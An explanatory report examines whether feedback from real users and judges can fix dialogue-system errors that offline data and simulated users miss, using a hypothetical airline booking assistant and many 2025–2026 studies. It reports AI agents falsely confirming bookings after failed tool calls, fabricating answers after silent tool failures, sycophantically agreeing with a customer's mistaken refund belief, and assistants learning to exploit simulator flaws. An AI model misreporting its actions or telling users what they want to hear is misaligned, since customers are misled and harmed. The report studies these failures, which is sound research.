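# Whether feedback from users and judges can correct what a dialogue system's training missed

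## What the claim says and how dialogue systems are trained

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people to complete a task, answer questions or chat. Examples include customer-service chatbots, telephone booking lines and general assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers do much of the training before release, using recorded conversations and programs that simulate users. The people who use the system after release differ from both the recorded speakers and the simulated users. They change their minds, leave things out and hold mistaken beliefs, and the system makes errors with them that its training did not reveal. Some developers hold that they can correct these errors by training the system on real users' ratings and reactions, or on a judge's scores of their conversations. Whether this works depends largely on the type of error.

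### How developers build a dialogue system

The policy is the part of the system that chooses the next reply or action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines it as a function that maps each state of the environment to a probability distribution over actions. In a dialogue, the state is roughly the conversation so far. Older telephone systems had a small separate component for the policy. The one in *Continuously Learning Neural Dialogue Management* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) handled restaurant enquiries. It chose among five kinds of move (request, offer, confirm, select, say goodbye), and another module turned the move into a sentence. In a system built on a large language model, the model itself is the policy. Its actions include tool calls, which are structured commands to other software, such as a flight search.

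Training usually starts with imitation. Su and colleagues took 720 recorded restaurant dialogues, set aside a third for checking and testing, and adjusted their network until it predicted the recorded move at each turn. Language models acquire their question-and-answer manner similarly, by learning to reproduce example answers word by word. This is offline training, which uses data collected beforehand and involves no contact with the system's future users. Su and colleagues point out that imitation does not account for how a reply affects the rest of the conversation, that the recordings cannot cover every situation, and that whoever supplied the example replies may not have been very good at the job, especially on a noisy line.

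Reinforcement learning makes up for some of this by letting the system practise. The system tries out behaviour, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earned more reward. To practise, it needs someone to talk to, and *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes live testing with people as the gold standard but prohibitively expensive. Developers therefore use simulated users, which are programs that play the part of the user. Typically, a developer prompts a second language model with a goal and a manner. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* gives the example of a shopper who wants to exchange size 6 Adidas for size 7 and who writes concisely. The reward can come from a source other than the simulated user.

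*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of an airline agent. Each practice task consists of a customer profile, an instruction for the simulated customer, and the database state that a correct agent would leave behind. The model attempts each task four times. An attempt earns one point if it leaves the database in the right state and nothing otherwise, and training favours the attempts that score above the average of the four. On a separate set of 50 airline tasks, this raised the pass rate of the larger of two models from 58.0% to 68.0%, and adding carefully tuned points for intermediate steps raised it to 69.5%. The test also used a simulated customer, so these figures don't measure how much of the improvement carries over to real customers.

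Developers can check a database to confirm that a seat exists, but not to judge whether an explanation was clear or an apology appropriate. For such qualities they use a reward model, a model trained to predict how a person would rate a reply. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences between alternative answers and fit a reward model to them, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In the standard form, the people are hired raters. The prompts come from a fixed collection and the model's answer doesn't affect the next prompt, so nobody replies to its answers. Lambert calls the resulting reward "at best a proxy" for what developers want.

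In this report, a judge is anyone or anything other than the user that scores a conversation, such as a reward model, a language model with scoring instructions or a human reviewer. Deployment feedback consists of real users' ratings, reactions and behaviour, and judges' scores of their conversations, gathered by a developer while the system is in use. It is explicit when the user gives a rating on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a star score. Implicit feedback is what the user's behaviour suggests about a reply, such as when the user corrects it, repeats a request, makes an edit or leaves.

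### The weak form and the strong form

The claim that deployment feedback repairs what training missed goes back at least to 2011, when Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues trained a telephone system on callers' own ratings in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*. It returned in 2026 in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, where Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, who make the coding tool Cursor, argue that the user is the hardest part of the environment to simulate. The claim has a weaker and a stronger version, and people often switch between them when arguing about it.

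In its weak form, the claim is that feedback from use corrects some errors. A single well-documented repair would establish that much.

The strong form of the claim is that feedback from use corrects errors that more offline data or a better simulator, at the same cost, would leave in place. This is the version that matters to a developer with a budget, and testing it requires a comparison with those alternatives. Some theory supports it. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) derives a mismatch between the dialogue histories a system meets in training and those it meets in real conversations that grows quadratically with the number of turns, both for fixed logs and for prompted simulators. But the paper's proposed remedy is a simulator calibrated to human behaviour, which is one of the alternatives that feedback from use would have to outperform.

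In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, varying only the simulated user, and asked 283 people to compare the results. Training with a language model that role-played a user produced no measurable gain, with people preferring the trained assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time. When the simulator had been trained on messages from real chatbot users, the figure was 58.1%. Those messages were recorded from conversations with other systems, so the assistant's training included no real users' reactions to it.

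In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested 29 configurations of a card-support agent for the bank Nubank to choose a replacement for the model then in service. They ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations, with a language model as judge. In a later live comparison, the share of sessions that customers finished without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. Real customers thus provided a check on a choice already made using simulations. Training budgets also leave out the burden on customers, some of whom must suffer each error before customers can help correct it.

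### A booking assistant with three faults

Suppose an airline releases an assistant that searches flights, makes bookings and answers questions about refunds. It has three faults.

The first error shows up when customers change their dates midway. A customer asks for the 12th, looks at the fares and says the 19th would be better; a few turns later the assistant offers a seat on the 12th. Users notice this error, and it is common. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models the same tasks in two ways, with the final request either stated at once or reached through additions, replacements and withdrawals. The models fully solved between 58% and 64% of the tasks when the request was stated at once, between 29% and 45% with the fewest revisions, and between 18% and 26% with the most. Length alone does not explain the drop. The average score was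 0.778 for a single turn, 0.734 in a control with as many turns as the revised conversations but no change of request, and 0.469 with revisions. The heaviest condition has more changes of mind than most passengers would make. Still, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a different design in *TurnFlow*, where nine models passed between 43% and 60% of 490 scenarios and did worse when the user's goal shifted.

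*PersonaForge* (2026), a framework for simulating users, draws on real sessions in which people explicitly signalled an error in 38.7% of multi-turn conversations. About 7,000 of their corrections concerned lost context and only 316 concerned invented content. These counts don't show whether invention was rare or whether people mostly failed to notice it.

The assistant's second fault is to report a booking as made when the tool call failed. The customer reads the confirmation and finds out at the airport. This is a hidden error, one the user cannot notice at least during the conversation. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 393 failed conversations from an airline test in which a program compares the database with what the customer asked for. In 45% of them, the agent had announced a completed action that never took place. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026),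 in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, measured how often six models falsely reported success after a tool failure and found a rate of 22.8% under ordinary instructions.

How often a model fabricates depends heavily on how the tool fails. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) fed a model unusable tool results and counted how often it invented an answer or a false excuse. When the result carried an error status, the model never did so under their deployment-style prompt. When the status read "ok" but the value had been blacked out, it did so 45.3% of the time. Their tools looked up information and did not make bookings, but this failure closely parallels the dangerous case for the airline, in which a booking system returns "ok" with no booking reference. Adding one sentence that made the model declare, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded cut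 the overall rate from 14.10% to 0.87%. That repair took very little effort and used no user feedback, which is awkward for the strong form of the claim.

Errors can be hidden even when no tool has failed. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said he could apply for the reduced rate up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, but the airline's policy excluded applications after travel. The customer bought the tickets, applied, was refused and eventually won $812.02. A satisfaction survey at the end of the chat would probably have come back positive. The airline did receive feedback by email almost three months later, when an employee conceded the error and noted it so that the airline could update the chatbot.

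In the third fault, the customer mistakenly believes that his cheapest-class ticket is refundable and says so, and the assistant agrees. This is a welcome error, one that the user likes, and an instance of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared one model under four sets of instructions. When a simulated user pressed it to accept wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first stayed correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions. Yet across two studies with about 400 people, participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. They rated the deliberately sycophantic versions no better than the default. The participants were discussing public policy or polishing emails, so they did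 not go on to face a consequence like a refused refund. But a customer who rates the chat before applying for the refund has not faced that consequence yet either.

The three kinds of error differ in how the user perceives them at the time, regardless of their cause. Ratings provide no information about a hidden error. A welcome error is worse for training because the rating rewards it.

### Five conditions

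For feedback from use to correct an error, all of the following must hold:

1. The error occurs in use. If nobody books for a group, a fault in group bookings produces no feedback.
2. The rater can notice it. The customer sees the wrong date on the screen but has no view of the airline's database.
3. The rater reacts. Plenty of people who notice a wrong date will just ring the call centre.
4. The developer, or the developer's software, reads the reaction correctly. "No, the 19th" may be a complaint or one more change of plan, and a thumbs-down may be about the fare.
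5. The resulting update removes the error without adding others, and this stays true over repeated rounds.

Feedback cannot correct a fault if any one of these conditions fails. If the date fault spoils 1,000 conversations, 900 customers notice and one in ten of those presses thumbs-down, the developer gets 90 complaints, which may well be enough to work with. If the same 1,000 conversations instead end with the system falsely confirming a booking, hardly anyone objects before leaving, and any ratings they leave are mostly favourable. A judge with access to the booking records could notice the error when the customer cannot.

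The sections follow these conditions. They start with the errors that remain after training with recorded data and simulated users, and that real use can expose. They then cover what users and judges notice and how to read their reactions. The last sections cover the update, its results in live systems, and its effects when developers repeat it.

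## What training data and simulated users leave out

An airline that wants to train its booking assistant before release would probably start with transcripts from its own call centre. But those callers were speaking to a clerk, and people may write to a program quite differently. The clerks also seldom made the mistakes the assistant makes. When a caller changed the date from the 12th to the 19th, the clerk searched for the 19th. Few of the transcripts show a clerk offering the wrong date and correcting it after the caller objects, so the assistant gets very little training in how to recover from that mistake.

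### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much loss this can cause. They considered a policy that imitates an expert, here the clerk, and departs from the expert's choice in a share e of the turns in the expert's own conversations. If a conversation lasts T turns and a turn that goes wrong adds a loss of at most 1, the policy's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as e × T².

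With an error rate of 2% and ten turns, that comes to 0.02 × 100 = 2, the equivalent of two ruined turns in the average conversation. Two per cent of ten turns is only 0.2, but the total is higher because a mistake takes the policy into a conversation the expert would never have had, where the 2% error rate no longer applies. In the worst case, the policy then gets every remaining turn wrong. If mistakes are equally likely at every turn, the expected loss is at most 0.02 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 1.1 turns. The expected loss reaches 2 turns if the mistakes all fall on the opening turn, because an average error rate of 2% over ten turns then means a 20% chance of ruining all ten.

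*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a milder case, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. It sees the correct previous item in training but has only its own last guess in use. With the same 2% error rate and ten steps, the paper's formula gives about 0.98 mistakes, still almost five times 0.2.

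DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) addresses this problem by collecting corrections on the policy's own conversations. The developer trains a policy on the expert's conversations, then lets it hold some itself. The expert marks the right move in each situation the policy reached. The developer adds these corrections to the data, retrains on everything and repeats the cycle. If the resulting policy errs at rate e on its own conversations, its excess cost over T turns is at most u × e × T, where u is the most that one wrong move can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1, the bound for ten turns at a 2% error rate drops from 2 to 0.2.

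The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of correction. The bound of 2 assumes a 2% error rate on the expert's conversations. The bound of 0.2 assumes the same rate on the policy's own conversations, which are more varied, so reaching it may take much more training. Mistakes also have to be recoverable. If the assistant buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day, even the best clerk may be unable to undo it. In the worst case, u is as large as T and the bound is again 2.

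The biggest problem with feedback from use is the lack of an expert. In DAgger, the expert supplies the right move, which here is to search again for the 19th. A thumbs-down on the same turn rules out only one of many possible replies and leaves the policy to find a better one by trial. A rating is therefore not a correction in the sense that the proof requires, and the lower bound does not apply to it. A customer who types "No, the 19th" comes closer to giving a correction, but doesn't know which command the assistant should have sent to the booking system. The airline could get proper corrections by paying its clerks to review the assistant's conversations, and the customers in those conversations could be simulated.

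Newer theory also weakens the argument from compounding. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the quadratic growth depends on how the developer trains the imitator. They study training with the logarithmic loss, which language models use to learn to imitate text and which penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's actual move. They assume that the policy uses the same parameters at every turn, as a language model does, and that it can match the expert exactly. If the expert always makes the same move in the same situation, the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to T for a given number of recorded conversations. Corrections on the policy's own conversations cannot improve on that without further assumptions.

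Clerks are not that consistent, and for experts whose choices vary, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable, although a condition much like recoverability removes it. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse. Their results for text generation were mostly similar but less clear-cut. They acknowledge that imitation from fixed data may still be unstable in practice, for reasons their theory is too coarse to capture.

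So the quadratic bound is a worst case that a developer may not meet, which makes it weak support for the claim that contact with users is necessary. Training data that doesn't represent the system's users seems a more serious problem. All of these theorems assume that the policy will work in the same environment that produced the recordings, and in a dialogue the environment is mostly the user. If people treat a chat window differently from a clerk on the telephone, more telephone transcripts will not help, whatever loss function the developer uses. Developers usually substitute a simulated user for real ones.

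### Simulated customers and real ones

Cursor's makers consider users difficult to simulate, and two studies from 2026 measured this difficulty in customer service. Both used τ-bench, a test that simulates airline and retail customers and uses the kind of database check described earlier.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the simulated customer's place and follow its instructions in the test's 165 airline and retail tasks, with three people to a task. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models among the 31 simulators, reaching as high as 77.8%. The researchers call the simulated version an "easy mode".

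*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that different simulators also give different results for the same agent. When the researchers tested one agent on 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A team that switched to a newer simulator between two tests could easily mistake that nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

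They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels were based on how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer, from never to always, so its average success rate with the simulator was 50%. With participants in the United States, it succeeded 45.2% of the time. The two averages are close mostly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. At a given level of difficulty, the simulated and human rates differed by 15.1 percentage points on average. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0%. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, since each task's level was based on five simulated runs. Still, a developer who used the simulator to decide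 which tasks needed work would have picked some of the wrong ones.

The simulator was less accurate for some speakers than for others. Its average error was 11.7 points for white participants who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of the first group's conversations and 39.4% of the second group's. Among people aged 18 to 34, the only age group available in every country, the simulator was closest to speakers of Standard American English (13.0 points off) and furthest from speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian participants (18.9 points off for both). Success rates did not differ significantly between countries. The difference between the American dialects remained after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, and an airline that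 tested only with this simulator would not have detected it.

Some of the reasons are visible in the conversations. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) add evidence from outside customer service. They collected 2,124 conversations in which 146 people planned trips, meals, gifts or a course of study with an assistant, and 1,856 in which a language model played the user. The table compares some of their measurements with those from τ-bench.

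| What the user does | People | Simulated users | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a short message | 29.0% of turns | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% of turns | 14.6% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Switches to another approach | 8.4% of turns | 19.1% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Uses polite phrases | 19.9% of turns | 39.2% | Seshadri and colleagues |
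| Asks a question | 9.8% of turns | 18.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Average length of a message | 37 tokens | 178 tokens | Wang and colleagues |
| Promises to follow the advice | 13.6% of conversations | 95.6% | Wang and colleagues |

A simulated customer tends to give the name, email address, order number and date of purchase in one message, whereas a person is more likely to mention a return and wait for questions. When something goes wrong, people complain, while simulated customers often suggest another approach. Zhou and colleagues counted these reactions by matching words and patterns across whole conversations, so the counts include some unrelated to any mistake by the agent. Even so, an agent that practises with such customers rarely has to ask for missing details or handle an objection. The airline assistant needs to do both when a passenger changes dates.

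The causes of failure also differed between simulated and human users. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of the simulated conversations and 24.5% of the human ones, and the user alone in 40.0% of the simulated conversations and 62.2% of the human ones. The last figure may overstate how often real customers are at fault, because the participants were following written instructions that they could misread, and real customers have no such instructions. In both τ-bench studies the people were paid to play customers, and passengers with their own money at stake could differ from the simulators in further ways.

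### How simulated users rate

A simulated user can also supply the rating, so the developer need not ask people, but the raw ratings are nearly useless. In Wang and colleagues' planning conversations, simulated users gave purely positive feedback in 99.6% of cases, while people did so in 25% and gave no feedback in 72%. Asked to score the practical usefulness of the advice from 0 to 2, simulated users gave an average of 1.997 and people 1.573. The people talked to a wider range of assistants, which may account for some of the difference.

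An average score of 1.997 out of 2 is a problem for training as well as for testing. If every attempt at a task gets full marks, none scores above the group's average, so the model learns nothing from them under the method described earlier for the airline agent.

Zhou and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.1, rate the same conversations as the human participants, using the same survey. The model overrated how human the agent seemed by about 55% of the length of the scale, and it also overrated people's willingness to use the agent again. It rated task success slightly lower than the participants did. Because the errors run in different directions, a developer could not fix them by subtracting a constant from every score.

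The database check's results also differed from participants' judgments. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed. The check accepts only one final state of the database, but a customer may be content with another. Later audits also found faults in some of the tasks. However, some of the satisfied participants may have been misled, like the passenger who reads a false confirmation. The study does not separate them from people whose problem the agent solved in a way the check did not accept.

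### Fitting the simulator to real messages

Attempts to fix these problems with better instructions to the simulator have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits moved closer to people's and others moved further away, and its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a scale of 100. Seshadri and colleagues got better results from a narrower change. Telling the simulated customer to be less polite reduced the error for some of the groups it had represented worst.

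The alternative is to train the simulator on messages that real users wrote. The most direct evidence that this helps the assistant comes from the experiment by Suh and colleagues mentioned earlier. All their simulators started from the same 14-billion-parameter language model. The simplest version gave the model a goal and told it to play a user. Another version opened each conversation with a real user's first message, and a third added a personality, such as impatience. For the fitted version, they trained the model to reproduce what users wrote in about 269,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with GPT models.

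A separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter assistant then practised with each simulator. Two language models scored every practice conversation from 0 to 10 using the same guide, so the choice of simulator affected what the assistant had to respond to but not how the conversations were scored. Afterwards, the 283 participants wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with two of the assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn for at least five turns.

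Based on their choices, the assistant trained with the plain role-player had a win rate of 50.6% against the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), and the one trained with the fitted simulator had a win rate of 58.1% (54.3% to 61.8%). In a direct comparison of the two trained assistants, the one trained with the fitted simulator won 57.3%.

Role-play training raised the assistant's average score with its own training partner from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people saw no measurable improvement. A developer who watched only the training score would have thought the training had worked. When the fitted simulator replaced the training partner, the same assistant scored 72.9, while the assistant trained on the fitted simulator scored 82.5.

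Suh and colleagues tested the intermediate versions on WildBench, a set of hard requests from real conversations, using a different group of language models as judges. The win rate against the untrained assistant was 55.4% after training with the plain role-player, 59.9% with real opening messages, 61.3% with personalities and 68.4% with the fitted simulator. Using a larger and more capable role-player did not improve the win rate significantly, but enlarging the fitted simulator to 32 billion parameters raised it to 75.0%. The fitted simulator's advantage over the plain role-player was largest in creative writing, role-playing and editing, and not significant in mathematics or coding. More realistic simulated users seem to have improved how the assistant dealt with people but changed its problem-solving little.

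This weakens the strong form of the claim, because records of real use closed part of the gap between training and use without any feedback on the assistant. WildChat users did react to the replies they got, and the simulator learned to imitate those reactions, but nobody used them as a reward. An airline with a few years of chat logs could do something similar before its new assistant talks to any customers.

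Training might not need the simulator. In a further test, Suh and colleagues trained the assistant by giving it a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and having the same judges score its next reply. On WildBench, this assistant beat all the ones trained with role-players and was level with the one trained with the fitted simulator, winning 49.3% of comparisons. WildBench suits this kind of training because it also tests a single reply to a fixed conversation. Over several turns with simulated users, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator scored higher, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100.

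The experiment doesn't show how much feedback from the assistant's own users would have added, because none of the assistants trained on any. The 58.1% is only a baseline for such feedback to beat at a similar cost, and it comes from one small assistant and a few writing tasks.

Fitted simulators have a poorer record in customer service. Four of the simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested had been trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation. One of them, UserLM, had learned from the user's side of WildChat, like the simulator in the writing experiment. All four scored between 47 and 67 out of 100 for similarity to people, while the best general-purpose models scored about 75 and groups of real people, compared with one another, scored 92.7. The agent succeeded less often with these four than with people, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble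 following the complicated instructions for each task. One simulator sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Training on people's chats with a general assistant seems to prepare a simulator poorly for playing an airline passenger with a booking number and a set of constraints. Training on the airline's own logs might work better, but neither study tested a simulator fitted to real customer-service conversations.

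A fitted simulator can also become less accurate as the assistant changes during training. The simulator learned how people respond to the assistants in its data, and the new assistant steers conversations into situations that the data doesn't cover. The assistant may then learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Suh and colleagues suggest starting each practice conversation from a real one and simulating only a few turns. They also suggest periodically releasing the improved assistant, collecting new conversations and refitting the simulator to them, much as DAgger adds new data in each cycle. Refitting would require contact with users, but still not ratings from them.

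### When a crude simulator is good enough

Some skills do not seem to need a realistic user. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask better questions before producing an image, without using records of people talking to assistants. A language model split very detailed descriptions of photographs into separate details, such as the colour of a car. For each description, it hid up to 15 details and rewrote the rest as a short request. A simulated user who knew the full description answered the assistant's questions but volunteered nothing. The assistant then wrote its own full description, and its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered.

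In simulation, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2% when the assistant could ask one question for each hidden detail. Training made no significant difference when the assistant could ask nothing, so the improvement came from the questions and not from better guessing.

The gain carried over to people. In a preregistered study, 76 participants looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they wanted. Each did three rounds with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one. Both assistants' questions brought the final image closer to the photograph, but the average improvement was nearly twice as large with the trained one (0.0160 versus 0.0085 on a similarity measure). With the trained assistant, participants answered 2.81 questions per round instead of 4.90 and finished in about seven and a half minutes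 instead of nine. However, the questions and answers were longer, and the average dialogue grew from about 195 words to 267.

The study tests one model on one task and compares it only with the same model before training, so another method might have done as well. Participants' goal was also unusually fixed, because the photograph stayed in front of them and they had no reason to change their minds.

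Those restrictions help explain why such a simple simulator worked. It only had to answer factual questions from a text it was given, and the developers knew the hidden details, so they could score the result without relying on anyone's opinion. The role-player in the writing experiment had the harder job of deciding at each turn what a person would want next.

The airline assistant's date fault is closer to the image task than to the writing task. A developer can instruct a simulated passenger to ask for the 12th and switch to the 19th after seeing the fares, and a program can check which date the assistant booked. For the false confirmation, the developer can make a test version of the booking system return "ok" with no booking reference, and what the simulated passenger says hardly matters. Even the refund error can be simulated, with a passenger who insists that a cheapest-class ticket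 is refundable and a program that checks the assistant's answer against the fare rules. The developer has to know about each fault first. Real conversations are a good place to find faults, but a few transcripts may be enough, and the training can then take place in simulation.

In the image study by Pranav M R and colleagues, real participants stopped answering questions sooner with the better assistant, a pattern the study's simulator could not produce. The researchers had also built an impatient simulated user, but it stopped after a random number of questions and was more likely to stop as the conversation went on. Training with it gave no clear advantage, even in tests with impatient simulated users. The researchers suspect that people keep answering while they feel something important is still missing and stop once they have conveyed it. They propose building this behavior into the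 next simulator.

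## What users' reactions tell a system

In the image study, people stopped answering questions once the assistant seemed to have understood them. Airline customers may also signal what they think of a reply by rating it thumbs up or down, objecting, asking again, editing a draft, writing more or less, leaving, or coming back. All of these reactions can have causes other than the reply's quality. The common ones are hard to interpret, and customers rarely give the most deliberate ones.

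### Thumbs and stars

A thumbs-down is a clear complaint, but very few users give one. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sampled 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese assistant and found 65 dislikes, a rate of 0.16%. Programmers in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns with a coding assistant, and those ratings fell in 2% of their conversations. Users of the Asta research tools rated fewer than 2% of the reports they received, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026). If customers rated 2% of the 1,000 conversations that the date fault spoiled, the airline would get 20 ratings, not the 90 complaints assumed earlier.

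Part of the reason is that rating a reply doesn't help users with their current task. Another part is the design of the feedback forms. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, reviewed 32 products that ask for feedback and found common faults, including hard-to-find controls, unclear wording and little attention to what users would gain.

A small sample is a bigger problem when the people who rate are not typical users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude, describes the raters as self-selected and probably more inclined to rate very good and very bad conversations. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of recommendation feeds, adds that explicit feedback tends to come from more expressive people. Collecting more ratings does not remove this bias. A million ratings from frequent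 flyers who like terse answers would not show what a nervous first-time passenger needs.

The timing of a rating also affects what a model learns from it. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict users' reactions to Meta's social chatbots. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did give one to the concrete answer that followed, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. An airline assistant trained to maximise this predictor's score might stop asking whether the customer wants a return ticket. Many thumbs-up came at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was flattering the user or saying good night. The predictor also learned to recognise topics that attract more thumbs-up, and it gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns. Nie and colleagues concluded that these predictors were unsuitable as a direct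 reward, though they still used them as an extra score when choosing training examples.

Some years earlier, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues had found problems with star ratings in machine translation. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), they studied 148,000 ratings that eBay shoppers had given to Spanish translations of product titles. Half the titles had five stars. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the translations again, their scores did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). For example, shoppers gave one listing for bush beans a single star, while the experts gave it 4.66 on average. The shoppers may have been rating the product, the photograph or the purchase instead of the translation. But the experts also agreed poorly with one another, so product titles may be hard to rate.

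Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a translation system on the ratings. Its BLEU score, which measures similarity to reference translations, was 28.38 before training and 28.19 afterwards. It was also 28.19 when they shuffled the ratings, so the system had learned nothing from them. Imitating only the five-star translations raised the score to 34.35, but imitating a random selection of the same size raised it to 34.16, and the difference was not significant. The system had benefited from seeing product titles, regardless of how shoppers had rated them.

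Shoppers' clicks were more useful. When someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded the system for the words that the title shared with the search. The share of search words that appeared in new translations rose to 68.1%, from 63.2% when the system trained on the same translations without this reward. The BLEU score rose only from 34.39 to 34.52, so most of the gain was in what they had rewarded. They had to mix the reward with ordinary training because the system would otherwise have learned to output only the search words.

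### Corrections and repeated requests

Users correct an assistant much more often than they praise it. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to classify users' messages in the WildChat collection. Opening requests made up 27.1% of the messages and new requests another 40.4%. In 26.5%, the user tried again with feedback, such as a clarification or an objection. In 4.8%, the user repeated the request without adding anything, and 1.25% were praise.

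After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback, partly because people who got a good answer early have little reason to stay.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first. They counted outright corrections, rephrasing and requests for missing information as feedback. In the WildChat conversations, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards. In conversations from LMSYS, a site where people compare chatbots, the counts were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. These shares are higher than Jin and colleagues', probably because the sample was small and consisted of longer conversations. Software may also miss a lot of feedback, since a language model labelling the same conversations found only 36% of what Liu and colleagues had marked.

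A correction contains more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but many messages that look like corrections are not complaints. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) compares two ways of finding designs in a creative product. Users of a conventional gallery reformulated 33.1% of their requests, usually because the results were irrelevant. Users of the chat assistant reformulated 44.4%. This higher rate does not necessarily mean the assistant was worse, because most of these users were looking at a finished design and wanted to change it, with messages such as "make it bluer".

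Repeated requests are ambiguous in a similar way. Hong and colleagues found 10,337 repeats and 4,773 rephrasings in their 40,000 sessions, compared with 199 complaints and 187 dismissals. They detected the repeats by their similar wording and had a language model check them. A passenger who asks for fares to Lisbon on the 12th and then on the 19th sends two nearly identical messages and may be content. If the second message is the same as the first, something has probably gone wrong, but the developer still has to work out what.

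### Why training on complaints gave mixed results

Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints make good training data. They took conversations in which a user had complained about a reply and asked a stronger model to answer the original request again, once with the complaint included and once without it. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers.

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, the objections helped in three of four comparisons. With WildChat data, Vicuna scored 6.86 out of 10 when the stronger model had seen the objections and 6.38 when it had not. On WildBench, where the requests are longer and more detailed, the objections lowered the score in all four comparisons. Vicuna's fell from 27.97 to 23.38, below the 26.0 it had scored before any training, and Mistral's fell from 51.66 to 31.80.

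One possible explanation is the way Liu and colleagues built the training examples. If a user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan, the new example paired the original request with a vegan recipe. A model trained on many such examples learns to guess at unstated wishes. This may help with a short, vague question, but it can lead the model away from the instructions in a detailed request. Liu and colleagues suggest both this explanation and a simpler one, that WildBench is harder, but did not test either. Choosing conversations because they contained a complaint didn't help on WildBench, even when the stronger model ignored the complaint. Random conversations did slightly better with all four combinations of model and data.

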